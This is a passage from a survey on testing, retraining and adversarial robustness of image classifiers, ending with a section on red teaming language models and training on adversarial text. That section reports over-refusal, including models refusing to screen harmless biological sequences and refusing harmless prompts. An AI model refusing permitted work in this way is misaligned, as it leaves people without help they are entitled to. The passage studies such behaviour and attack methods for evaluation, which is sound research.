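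Test generators are producing more realistic images. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people rated the new method's images as up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) test models that describe a car's interior from a camera image. Their program renders a cabin with a chosen driver, pose, lighting and luggage, and searches for settings that produce wrong descriptions. The models failed up to ten times as often on the scenes it found as on randomly generated ones. Sorokin and Friedl also ask whether the failures recur when someone physically recreates the scene, which is a stricter test than asking people whether the rendering looks right.

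Random scenes aren't an operational profile, because luggage and lighting don't vary at random in real cars. The tenfold difference shows that the search is good at finding failures, but it doesn't show that those failures are common. A carmaker could count how often each setting occurs in real cars, which is much easier than estimating probabilities for pixels. It would also need to count combinations of settings, since dark cabins and tired drivers both occur mostly at night.

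Human judgement is expensive, so some testers use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so testers can reject images with a large rebuilding error. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the decisions of two such checkers matched people's 78% of the time. On ImageNet, the checkers accepted every image, including the 40% of Sinvad's images that people rejected. On house numbers, they rejected nearly all the black-and-white digits from a tool called DeepJanus, although people accepted 61% of them. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of image similarity and ask people to label selected images. This improved average accuracy by at least 12.9% over the methods they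 compared it with.

### Estimating an operational profile for images

Most attempts to estimate how common an image is rely on the same kind of autoencoder. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) and *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) use similar procedures.

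Ideally, developers begin by collecting photos that users send. The photos don't need labels, because the profile describes only which photos arrive. They then train a VAE on the photos and keep only the short list of numbers it produces for each one. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reduce each picture's 3,072 values to eight. Photos with similar features should be close together in this compressed space.

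The next step, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on each compressed photo and averages the curves:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_{h_i}(z-\mu_i)$$

Here $z$ is any point in the compressed space, $\mu_i$ is the position of photo $i$, and $K_{h_i}$ is a bell curve of width $h_i$. Huang and colleagues take the width from the VAE, which encodes each photo as a small cloud instead of a single point. The estimate $\hat p(z)$ is high where many photos lie close together.

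Compression discards fine detail, so this density describes which kinds of photos are common but not which pixel noise they carry. Dong and colleagues assume that all versions within a small distance of a photo are equally likely. Huang and colleagues instead use perceptual quality, a score for how closely the altered picture resembles the original. One such score is the mean squared error, the average squared change in a pixel value, and a lower error means a closer resemblance. Zhao and colleagues call naturalness a fallback for when nobody can estimate the profile in such detail.

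How good a picture looks is a weak guide to how likely it is to occur in use. Suppose a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to each of a picture's 3,072 values. The mean squared error will be within about 8% of its expected value in almost every picture. A version with half the expected error looks better and scores higher on perceptual quality, but the camera will practically never produce it. Different measures of naturalness may also give contradictory results, according to *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025).

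One problem with the density estimate is that Huang and colleagues fit it to training pictures and assume that future inputs will have the same distribution. If the animal app's training set contained equal numbers of dogs, cats and pandas, pandas would make up a third of the estimated profile but only 1% of users' photos. Developers who knew the true shares could correct this by giving each panda picture a weight of 0.03, the share in use divided by the share in training. This would not work for dark rooms if the training set had no photos of them. Dong and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with simulations, expert knowledge and data from similar products.

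The number of possible kinds of image also grows exponentially with the number of values used to describe each image. In an example with two values per input, Dong and colleagues divide the space into 250 × 250 cells, or 62,500. Eight values would give about $1.5\times10^{19}$ cells at the same resolution, and almost all of them would contain no photos. If one in 10,000 of users' inputs falls in a failure region, a collection of 10,000 photos has a 37% chance of containing none from that region. The estimated density in the region then depends mostly on the width of the bell curves around other photos.

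The compressed space may also fail to separate pictures by class. Huang and colleagues grouped compressed pictures by similarity and compared the groups with the true classes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.57 for handwritten digits, 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 for house numbers. A density estimate for house numbers may therefore reflect colour and brightness much more than which digit a picture shows. Pictures generated from the fitted densities resembled the training data far more than those generated from random points in the space, but this is evidence only about the training data, not about the pictures a system receives in use.

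Even a good estimate can go out of date after release. If dark-room cats rose from 4% to 8% of photos in winter, replacing photos of dogs in daylight, model A's θ would rise from 0.14 to 0.18 without any change to the model. Dong and colleagues propose updating the density as new photos arrive and adding a change-point detector, a statistical method for detecting sudden shifts. Neither needs labels, so they can detect a change in the inputs but not whether the model handles the new ones correctly.

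### Searching where failures are likely to matter

Huang and colleagues use the estimated density to decide where to look for adversarial examples. They call their method hierarchical distribution-aware testing, because it treats the kind of picture and the pixel changes separately. Each search starts from an existing picture, called a seed, and they rank the possible seeds by

$$\text{score}(x)=\hat p(z_x)\times\text{fragility}(x),$$

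where $z_x$ is the compressed version of $x$. The score imitates the formula for $q$, with density in place of the chance that an input is near $x$ and fragility in place of the chance that the model fails there.

Measuring fragility directly would use up the testing budget, so it is predicted from the seed picture alone. One indicator is how steeply the model's loss changes as the seed's pixels change. Another is how close the model's output for the seed is to its output for a picture of a different class. On five datasets, the correlation between these indicators and measured robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 in absolute value.

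They then compared their seeds with random ones and with seeds from two established methods. DeepGini picks pictures for which the model spreads its probability over several labels, and surprise-based selection picks pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. The table gives the average normalised density for 100 seeds.

| Dataset | Density × fragility | Random | DeepGini | Surprise-based |
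|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| SVHN | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

As Huang and colleagues say, the large difference is unsurprising because they selected their seeds partly for high density. It doesn't mean that users meet these seeds nine or twelve times as often as random ones. If the test pictures followed the operational profile, random seeds would already be a fair sample of what users send. The figures for DeepGini and surprise-based selection are more informative, since they show that two common ways of choosing test pictures favour unusual ones.

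The densest points can also have few of the photos that users send near them. In one dimension, 68% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre, but in eight dimensions only about 0.2% does, although the density is still highest at the centre. A tester who used only the top-ranked seeds could therefore miss most users' photos.

Around each seed, a genetic algorithm searches for failures. It starts with 1,000 copies of the picture, each with different random noise. In each round it favours the fittest copies, mixes the pixels of pairs and randomly alters some of the results, always staying within a fixed distance of the seed. The measure of fitness alternates between

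$$F_1=J(x')\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_2=J(x')+\alpha L(x,x').$$

$J$ is the model's highest probability for a wrong label minus its probability for the right one, so a positive value means the model fails. $L$ is perceptual quality and $\alpha$ sets its importance. The algorithm uses $F_1$ until most copies make the model fail, then switches to $F_2$ to make the changes less visible. It switches back if too many copies no longer make the model fail. An ordinary genetic algorithm that used $F_2$ throughout with a large $\alpha$ lost every copy that made the model fail. In the two-step version, about 60% of the copies still made it fail.

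On CIFAR-10, both the genetic algorithm and PGD found a failure around every selected seed. The genetic algorithm's pictures were closer to the originals, but it took 709 seconds compared with PGD's 10. If less visible noise is no more common in use, running PGD from the same seeds may give most of the benefit in a fraction of the time. The genetic algorithm does have the advantage of needing only the model's outputs, not its weights.

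In the same study, PGD found failures around 79% of the selected MNIST seeds, but random noise of the size tested would almost never cause a failure on a typical handwritten digit. Around those selected seeds, the average logarithm of the share of random changes that caused a failure was −22, which corresponds to at most three failures in ten billion. On CIFAR-10, the typical share was at most about one in a million around random seeds and at most 8% around selected ones. The ordinary averages could be much higher, because averaging logarithms gives little weight to the few most fragile pictures.

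### Attackers

An attacker doesn't wait for random noise. The main difficulty in describing attackers with a probability distribution is that they choose their inputs after studying the model. If $Q_f$ is the distribution of inputs that attackers send to model $f$, their success rate is

$$\theta_{\text{attack}}(f)=\sum_x Q_f(x)\cdot\mathrm{fail}_f(x).$$

Attackers respond to a repair by changing $Q_f$. Suppose the panda with crafted noise in the invented app came from an attacker. If the attacker ran the search again after the repair and found another failure, θ would return to 0.0010. The earlier calculation of fixed and broken inputs doesn't allow for this, because it uses the same profile before and after the repair.

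Worst-case testing makes sense in security because an attacker needs only one input that works, even if nearly all the others would fail. A security team that looked only at the ordinary *PRBench* network's high score under mild random noise would badly underestimate the danger, since PGD made the network misclassify every picture. If a model is correct under every allowed change, attackers who keep to those changes can't succeed, whatever they know about the model.

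Attackers don't have to keep to those changes, however. The attacks that Fazlija and colleagues studied recolour or redraw parts of a picture, so they can get around defences such as adversarial training against small pixel changes. People noticed the alterations, but that gives little protection if the target is an automatic filter and no person looks at the picture. A worst-case score therefore covers only the attacks that the test allows.

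Security and ordinary reliability need separate measures. A report could give θ for ordinary users alongside the effort an attack requires, such as the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of queries, hours or dollars. For example, the genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues, with 1,000 copies per round, typically found its first failure in fewer than 200 rounds, or at most about 200,000 queries. A service that limited each account to 1,000 photos a day could delay such an attacker by up to 200 days. PGD needs only a few steps, but the attacker must have the model's weights or a similar model to practise on. Publishing the weights could make an attack far easier without changing θ for ordinary users.

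Combining the two measures into one failure rate would require knowing what share of inputs comes from attackers, and that share would probably grow as attacks became easier. A single rate would also hide conflicts between the two goals, such as those that arise in choosing between the ordinary and the PGD-trained network in *PRBench*. If users have mildly noisy photos, the better network for a company to release depends largely on whether anyone would gain by fooling it.

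## What retraining on adversarial examples changes

Finding an adversarial example does not change the model. The failure rate θ changes only when developers retrain the model on the examples they found, which also changes how it handles photos that nobody tested.

A programmer who fixes a bug usually edits a few lines of code, and the program behaves as before on inputs that never reach them. Retraining instead moves the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one label from inputs that get another. Suppose a simple animal app scores each photo and answers "cat" when the score is above 5. A cat in a dark room scores 4.6, so the app calls it a dog. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 corrects this photo and every other cat photo that scores between 4.5 and 5, including photos no tester has seen. However, the app will now also label every dog in that range a cat.

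A neural network can bend its boundary in much more complicated ways, but each training step has the same double effect. A step on an adversarial example $x'$ with label $y$ changes the weights $w$ by $-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w,x',y)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To a first approximation, the loss on any other input $u$ with label $y_u$ then changes by

$$\Delta L(u) \approx -\eta\;\nabla_w L(w,u,y_u)\cdot\nabla_w L(w,x',y).$$

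If training on each input would change the weights in similar ways, the product is positive and the loss on $u$ falls, but if the changes would be opposite, the loss rises. This is true whether or not $u$ looks like $x'$ or is common in use, so developers have to measure the effect on θ.

### Retraining with five sources of test cases

Huang and colleagues carried out such a measurement to find out whether their distribution-aware test cases make better training material than others. They used ten networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten for house numbers (SVHN), each trained from different random starting weights. They then trained the networks for another ten rounds on the original training pictures plus 500, 5,000 or 50,000 test cases from one of five sources:

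- PGD.
- Coverage-guided testing, which adds noise to pictures and tries to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive.
- A search that uses an autoencoder to discard pictures unlike the training data ("outlier filter" in the table).
- Pictures generated directly from an autoencoder's compressed space ("generated").
- The authors' own method, which picks dense, fragile seeds and then searches for barely visible changes ("distribution-aware").

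To score the retrained networks, they drew 10,000 pictures from their estimated profile and found a new adversarial example near each one. The original networks score zero because the examples were chosen to be ones they got wrong. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on the ordinary test set, then on the adversarial examples.

| Source | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 5,000 | MNIST, 50,000 | SVHN, 500 | SVHN, 5,000 | SVHN, 50,000 |
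|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.7 / 0 | | | 94.9 / 0 | | |
| PGD | 97.6 / 46.3 | 97.1 / 84.1 | 96.9 / 90.5 | 93.3 / 46.4 | 81.4 / 72.9 | 63.8 / 70.1 |
| Coverage-guided | 98.9 / 36.7 | 98.8 / 48.9 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 94.1 / 16.2 | 85.7 / 38.6 | 76.4 / 56.6 |
| Outlier filter | 98.1 / 40.2 | 97.9 / 45.7 | 97.1 / 51.1 | 94.8 / 11.2 | 80.2 / 16.2 | 72.2 / 18.2 |
| Generated | 97.9 / 37.7 | 97.4 / 47.3 | 97.1 / 55.4 | 92.1 / 12.2 | 82.3 / 20.6 | 78.2 / 24.0 |
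| Distribution-aware | 98.5 / 89.7 | 98.4 / 96.7 | 98.2 / 99.1 | 93.9 / 51.2 | 88.7 / 86.9 | 80.6 / 91.3 |

On handwritten digits, retraining with cases from any of the sources corrected many errors on adversarial examples and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points. On house numbers, networks retrained with 50,000 PGD cases got 36% of ordinary images wrong, seven times as many as before retraining. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 cases lowered their accuracy on both ordinary images and adversarial examples.

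In that run, the networks' accuracy on their training data stayed at 94%, but they became much less accurate on new pictures. A developer who checked for damage by rerunning the networks on the training pictures would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Retraining on the distribution-aware cases gave the best results on the adversarial examples in every column and, with 5,000 or 50,000 cases, kept the most accuracy on ordinary house numbers. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of accuracy to the weakness of their examples. PGD searches for pictures that the model gets badly wrong, while their search accepts pictures just across the decision boundary, so a smaller adjustment to the model is enough to correct its errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coverage-guided examples on SVHN were weaker still by their own measure, yet retraining on 5,000 or 50,000 of them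 reduced accuracy more.

Wrong labels probably explain part of the poor results of the outlier filter and the generated pictures. On SVHN, Huang and colleagues limit changes to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, because pictures of different digits differ by at least twice that much. The generated pictures differed from their starting pictures by 0.25 on average, and those from the outlier filter differed by 0.81. One generated picture labelled 7 looked more like a 1, so a network trained on it with that label would learn a mistake.

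The experiment also gives evidence of how far repairs spread, which the calculations for the debugger's nightmare had to assume. The 5,000 distribution-aware cases came from only 1,000 pictures, but in an evaluation based on 10,000 pictures, the retrained networks correctly classified 97% of the adversarial digits and 87% of the adversarial house numbers. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the score can give more weight to common kinds of picture, which the method also favours. Even so, retraining must have corrected many errors on adversarial examples near pictures that supplied none of the 5,000 cases.

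It is less clear how far the results apply beyond this experiment. With 50,000 cases, every picture used in the evaluation had also served as a starting point for retraining. The evaluation examples were the barely visible kind that the paper's method looks for, which gives that method an advantage over the other four. The experiment also had no control networks that trained for ten more rounds without adversarial examples, so some of the change in accuracy may come from the extra training.

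A more basic problem is that the evaluation examples are failures of the original networks. A retrained network may get all of them right and still fail on new examples close to them. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues attacked networks after full adversarial training, in which the search runs again for every batch. PGD succeeded on around 51% of randomly chosen house numbers, down from 98% for normally trained networks. The distribution-aware search, which picks fragile starting pictures, still succeeded around 96% of the time. Accuracy on stored failures is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained network would withstand an attacker who searches again.

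### The break-even share

Whether users gain from retraining depends on how many of their inputs resemble the adversarial examples. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs does and the rest resemble the ordinary test set. If the model's accuracy is $A$ on ordinary inputs and $R$ on adversarial ones, then

$$\theta = (1-p)(1-A) + p(1-R).$$

Let retraining lower $A$ by $a$ and raise $R$ by $b$. The change in the failure rate is

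$$\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}} = (1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative, meaning that users are better off, only when

$$p > p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For example, going from 500 to 50,000 PGD cases on SVHN lowered ordinary accuracy by 29.5 points and raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 23.7 points. The break-even share $p^*$ is 29.5 / (29.5 + 23.7), or about 55%, so the extra cases would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 55% of inputs were adversarial. The other entries are calculated the same way.

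| Change in the number of cases | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, distribution-aware | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 31% | 13% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | never pays | 65% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 to 50,000 | 55% | 25% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

On house numbers, each increase in the number of adversarial training cases was harder to justify than the one before. Adding the first 500 distribution-aware cases would help users if at least one input in 50 were adversarial, but adding the last 45,000 would help only if at least two in three were. A developer could therefore stop early and keep most of the benefit. SVHN has about 73,000 training pictures, so 500 cases make up less than 1% of the combined training data, but 50,000 make up about 40%, a higher share of adversarial inputs than most products receive.

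The MNIST figures are less precise because some of the losses in accuracy are only 10 or 20 pictures in a test set of 10,000. In the bottom row, the distribution-aware method has the higher break-even share only because retraining on its first 500 cases had already repaired 90% of the adversarial examples, which left little to gain. Retraining on 50,000 cases, compared with the original networks, has a break-even share of 0.5% for the distribution-aware method and 2.0% for PGD.

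Even 0.5% is a lot for a system that nobody attacks. Huang and colleagues estimated that, around a typical house number, random noise within the size limit makes the original networks fail less than once in $10^{20}$ tries. Users whose pictures differ from the test set only by noise of this kind would practically never send an adversarial example. If 1% of inputs did resemble the adversarial examples, going from 500 to 50,000 cases would raise θ on house numbers from 7% to 36% with PGD cases and from 7% to 19% with distribution-aware cases.

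An attacker could easily raise the share $p$ above these thresholds, but $b$ would then be too high an estimate of the gain, because it was measured on stored failures and an attacker can search for new ones. If the true gain from the larger set of distribution-aware cases on SVHN were 20 points instead of 40, the break-even share would rise from 25% to 40%.

### Why accuracy falls

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues offered an explanation for the loss of ordinary accuracy. A network can use faint clues that are reliable when combined but easy for an attacker to reverse. The following numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to theirs.

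Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and each picture contains one strong clue, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and 10,000 faint ones. The faint clues average +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single faint clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and a normally trained classifier will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every faint clue by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the sign of that average, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong clue instead, which a shift of 0.06 is too small to reverse. The classifier is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so the failure rate for users who never meet an attacker rises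 from 0.1% to 5%.

Real networks often show this trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a new training method in which a single parameter controls the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising it lowered ordinary accuracy and increased robustness in networks of two sizes. The method also improved on earlier ones in both respects, so the trade-off isn't fixed. The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk a good deal since the first experiments with PGD training, though the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 list still makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary one.

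How developers retrain also affects ordinary accuracy. With full adversarial training, Huang and colleagues' SVHN house-number networks lost 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy. The same type of network lost 31 points when they added 50,000 stored PGD cases to its training data. The two procedures also differ in length and other settings, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible, but training on adversarial house numbers clearly doesn't have to lower accuracy by 31 points. On handwritten digits, full adversarial training raised accuracy slightly, from 98.73% to 98.84%.

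Training on adversarial examples can even improve accuracy on ordinary inputs in harder tasks. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that networks perform worse when they treat ordinary and adversarial pictures as one population. A network uses normalisation statistics to rescale its internal signals, and their method, AdvProp, keeps a separate set for each kind of picture during training. After training, the network uses only the set for ordinary pictures. AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large classifier on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photos, by 0.7 points. When ordinary accuracy rises like this, $a$ is negative in the balance of fixed and broken inputs, so retraining lowers θ even if no user sends an adversarial example.

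### Adversarial training compared with random noise

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training methods for users whose pictures are noisy. They compared 229 networks, covering ten designs, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Six of the methods are forms of adversarial training. Others add random noise to the training pictures, which takes much less computation because it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples. To measure probabilistic robustness, they applied 100 random changes to each test picture.

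Every adversarial method improved probabilistic robustness as well as robustness to attack. On CIFAR-10, all six scored above 99% for uniform noise of up to 0.03, the size used in training, and above 93% for noise of up to 0.12. Networks trained on uniform noise reached 99% at 0.03 but only 70% at 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also gives probabilistic robustness with almost no extra effort, and cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods to achieve it.

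However, PGD training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which the benchmark's robustness scores leave out. With ResNet-18 networks, this accuracy fell from 96.3% to 90.2% on SVHN and from 76.0% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. With a smaller network on MNIST, it fell by only 0.2 points.

The table shows the share of all CIFAR-10 pictures that ResNet-18 networks classify correctly both before and after uniform noise of different sizes is added. This share is again ordinary accuracy multiplied by probabilistic robustness. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that looks for the change to a picture that most alters the network's output, whether or not the output becomes more wrong.

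| Training | No noise | Up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

By this measure, a network trained on random Gaussian noise beats both adversarially trained networks at every noise level up to 0.10. KL-PGD comes out ahead only with noise of up to 0.12. At 0.10, noise would have to correct almost a third of the PGD network's mistakes for it to match the Gaussian-trained network.

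Suppose some users' pictures carry noise of up to 0.10 and the rest carry none. The break-even share for PGD training is then 33%, meaning that it gives a lower θ than ordinary training if at least that share of the pictures is noisy. For training on Gaussian noise, the break-even share is only 5%. Gaussian noise training also beats PGD training on both kinds of picture, so it is better for any mixture of the two. PGD training does better if someone attacks the system, because training on random noise gives almost no protection. Under the strongest attack in the benchmark, the network trained on uniform noise classified no pictures correctly, while the PGD-trained network classified 46% correctly.

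The noise level at which adversarial training starts to help depends on the dataset and the network design. On SVHN, the ordinary ResNet-18 stays slightly ahead of the PGD-trained one even with noise of up to 0.12, by 89.8% to 88.1%. The same is true on CIFAR-10 for ViT-L, a much larger network first trained on other pictures, by 86.7% to 85.6%. Noise might correct enough mistakes to reverse gaps this small. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary ResNet-18 does poorly with noise of only 0.03, classifying 65% of pictures correctly. Uniform-noise training raises that to 73%, while PGD training lowers it to 58%. At 0.08, the ordinary network's accuracy is only 34%, and PGD training does slightly better than uniform-noise training, with 56% against 54%.

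AT-PR, one method in the benchmark, resembles the advice to test where failure regions are large. For each training picture, it runs PGD from several starting points and keeps the adversarial example with the largest surrounding area in which every picture fails. Compared with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.8% to 86.4% and slightly improved probabilistic robustness, but accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 46% to 44%. It also took 160 seconds per round of training, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for ordinary or noise training. The area is large only in terms of possible pixel changes, so users' pictures may still rarely fall in it.

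In the benchmark, the PGD-trained network resisted a 20-step attack on about 74% of its training pictures but only 49% of the test pictures, so roughly two-thirds of the protection carried over to new pictures. A network trained with a method that also rewards similar outputs before and after a picture is altered resisted the attack on 63% of its training pictures and 54% of the test pictures, although its ordinary accuracy was only 74%.

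Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. They derive an upper limit on the difference between a network's average loss on training pictures and on new ones. For adversarial training, the limit contains a term that grows with the size of the allowed changes and does not disappear as developers add training pictures. The limit for training on random noise has no such term. The actual gap may be well below the limit, but in the experiments, networks trained on random noise did have smaller gaps in probabilistic robustness than PGD-trained ones.

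### From pixel noise to realistic images

Uniform and Gaussian noise are easy to generate, but users' photos differ from the test set in other ways, such as lighting, viewpoint and background objects. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes gave little or no robustness to natural ones, such as the differences between two separately collected sets of photos. Training on larger and more varied collections of photos helped more often. A network can therefore do well on every noise test in a benchmark and still fail as often as before on users' new photos.

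This makes retraining on realistic scenes more promising than retraining on altered pixels. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) tried the first approach with a network developed in a project with the European Space Agency. The network assigns every pixel of a Mars image to a type of terrain, such as sand, soil or bedrock. Taking more photos of Mars is hardly feasible, so they use a simulator that draws the landscape from a chosen position and direction. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to imitate real pictures, then makes the result look like a Mars photo.

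They measure accuracy by comparing the network's terrain map with the correct one. For each terrain type, they divide the number of pixels that both maps assign to that type by the number that at least one map assigns to it. They average these scores over all the types. If an image has 100 pixels of sand and the network finds 90 of them but also labels 20 pixels of soil as sand, its score for sand is 90 / (100 + 20), or 75%.

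A search algorithm varies the position and direction to find images on which the network does badly. Many simulators can't supply the correct terrain map, so Attaoui and Pastore tested ways to spot mistakes without one. The most successful was to flip the image and compare the network's terrain maps for the two versions. The second map should be a mirror image of the first, so any other difference shows that at least one of them is wrong. This method can't catch mistakes that the network repeats on both images. A network that labelled every pixel as sand would pass, just as the classifier that calls every photo a dog passes some robustness tests.

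The search keeps a new image only if it differs enough from those already saved or if the network does worse on it than on the most similar saved image. This discourages the search from finding the same failure hundreds of times and spreads the tests over more failure regions, though not necessarily the ones a rover would encounter most often. An earlier version of the method, which did need the correct maps, also discounted images that were at least 70% sky as irrelevant, a very rough substitute for an operational profile.

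Retraining on the images found by the search gave better results than a random approach, whichever way of spotting mistakes guided the search. Comparing with a random approach is more useful than comparing with the original network, because extra training images might help wherever they come from. Flipping did as well as the earlier version. These results cover only one network and one task. Developers also need correct terrain maps for retraining, even if the search can run without them, but people would have to label only the saved images.

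The choice of GAN also affected the outcome. The earlier version turned correct terrain maps into realistic images, while the newer one converted the simulator's images directly. The search found the same kinds of scene with both, but in different proportions, and retraining on the newer version's images improved the network more. The mix of scenes in a generated set therefore depends partly on the GAN, and a developer who wants it to match a rover's route has to set it separately.

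## Adversarial data and red teaming for language models

In red teaming, people or other models test a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by writing text intended to make it fail. Image testers can alter a picture pixel by pixel or redraw it in a simulator. Red-team text doesn't have to resemble anything the model has handled correctly before. Developers then retrain the model on the failures or train a separate filter to catch them, but this helps users only if it lowers θ for the text they send.

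### What counts as a failure

An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but a chatbot can answer a request well or badly in countless ways. Developers therefore write rules for what counts as a failure, and people or another language model apply them. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a request that succeeds once may fail the next time. The yes-or-no value $\mathrm{fail}(x)$ in the definition of θ then becomes $\pi(x)$, the probability that the model fails on $x$:

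$$\theta=\sum_x Q(x)\,\pi(x)$$

A chatbot can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. Red teaming for harmful answers can't reveal wrongful refusals, so a model that refused every request would pass.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports two separate failure rates, the share of harmful prompts that the tested model complied with and the share of harmless prompts that it refused. A language model following written rules classified 7,376 replies as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. Ambiguous replies, such as a request for text that the user forgot to include, count towards the total but not as failures. That seems fair when text is missing, but a chatbot that answered every request with a needless question would also have a failure rate of zero on both measures.

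Calculating accuracy only on the inputs a model answers can hide its refusals altogether. *BioFirewall* (2026) had language models screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The accuracy figures for Sonnet and Opus cover only the sequences they agreed to screen, roughly half the set. A laboratory with similar harmless sequences would get no answer from Sonnet 5 for more than a third of them.

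Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $C$ the share of those that the model complies with, and $B$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. These two kinds of failure together contribute

$$hC+(1-h)B$$

to θ. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, halving $C$ from 40% to 20% lowers θ by 0.0002. Wrongly refusing one more harmless request in 5,000 cancels the gain. A harmful answer can do far more damage than a refusal, however, so developers need to look at the two rates separately as well.

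### Training on text written to fool a model

Three experiments from 2021 and 2022 tested whether adversarial text makes good training material. The models were much weaker than today's, and the results seem to conflict.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups, so differences between the groups' questions came from how they worked. The writers read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. Two groups tried to fool a question-answering model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and earned 15 cents for each success on top of 75 cents for the five questions. The third group saw no model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the different groups.

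The table shows how a third model, RoBERTa, performed after training on about 11,300 questions. Each figure is the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the expected ones. The last three columns show results on existing test collections. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, NewsQA is about news articles, and DROP requires arithmetic and was itself an adversarial collection.

| Training questions | Fooled BERT | Ordinary | Natural Questions | NewsQA | DROP |
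|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 74.4 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 24.4 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 48.0 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.6 | 33.8 | 34.1 |

Training on adversarial questions improved accuracy on other adversarial questions but mostly lowered it elsewhere. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on the ones that fooled BERT lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 6.5 points and raised it on adversarial ones by 6.3. By the break-even formula from the image experiments, it would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about half of users' questions were adversarial. For a mixture of successful and unsuccessful attempts to fool BERT,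 the break-even share is 27%.

Throwing away the unsuccessful attempts to fool BERT therefore made the training data worse, probably in part because this changed the mix of subjects. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each source, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus had little reason to ask for them, although users would still have done so.

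In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training data helped on a test that was not written to fool a model. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Writers produced 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second tried to fool the original model throughout, and a third saw no model. Experts separately wrote the roughly 1,000 test sentences.

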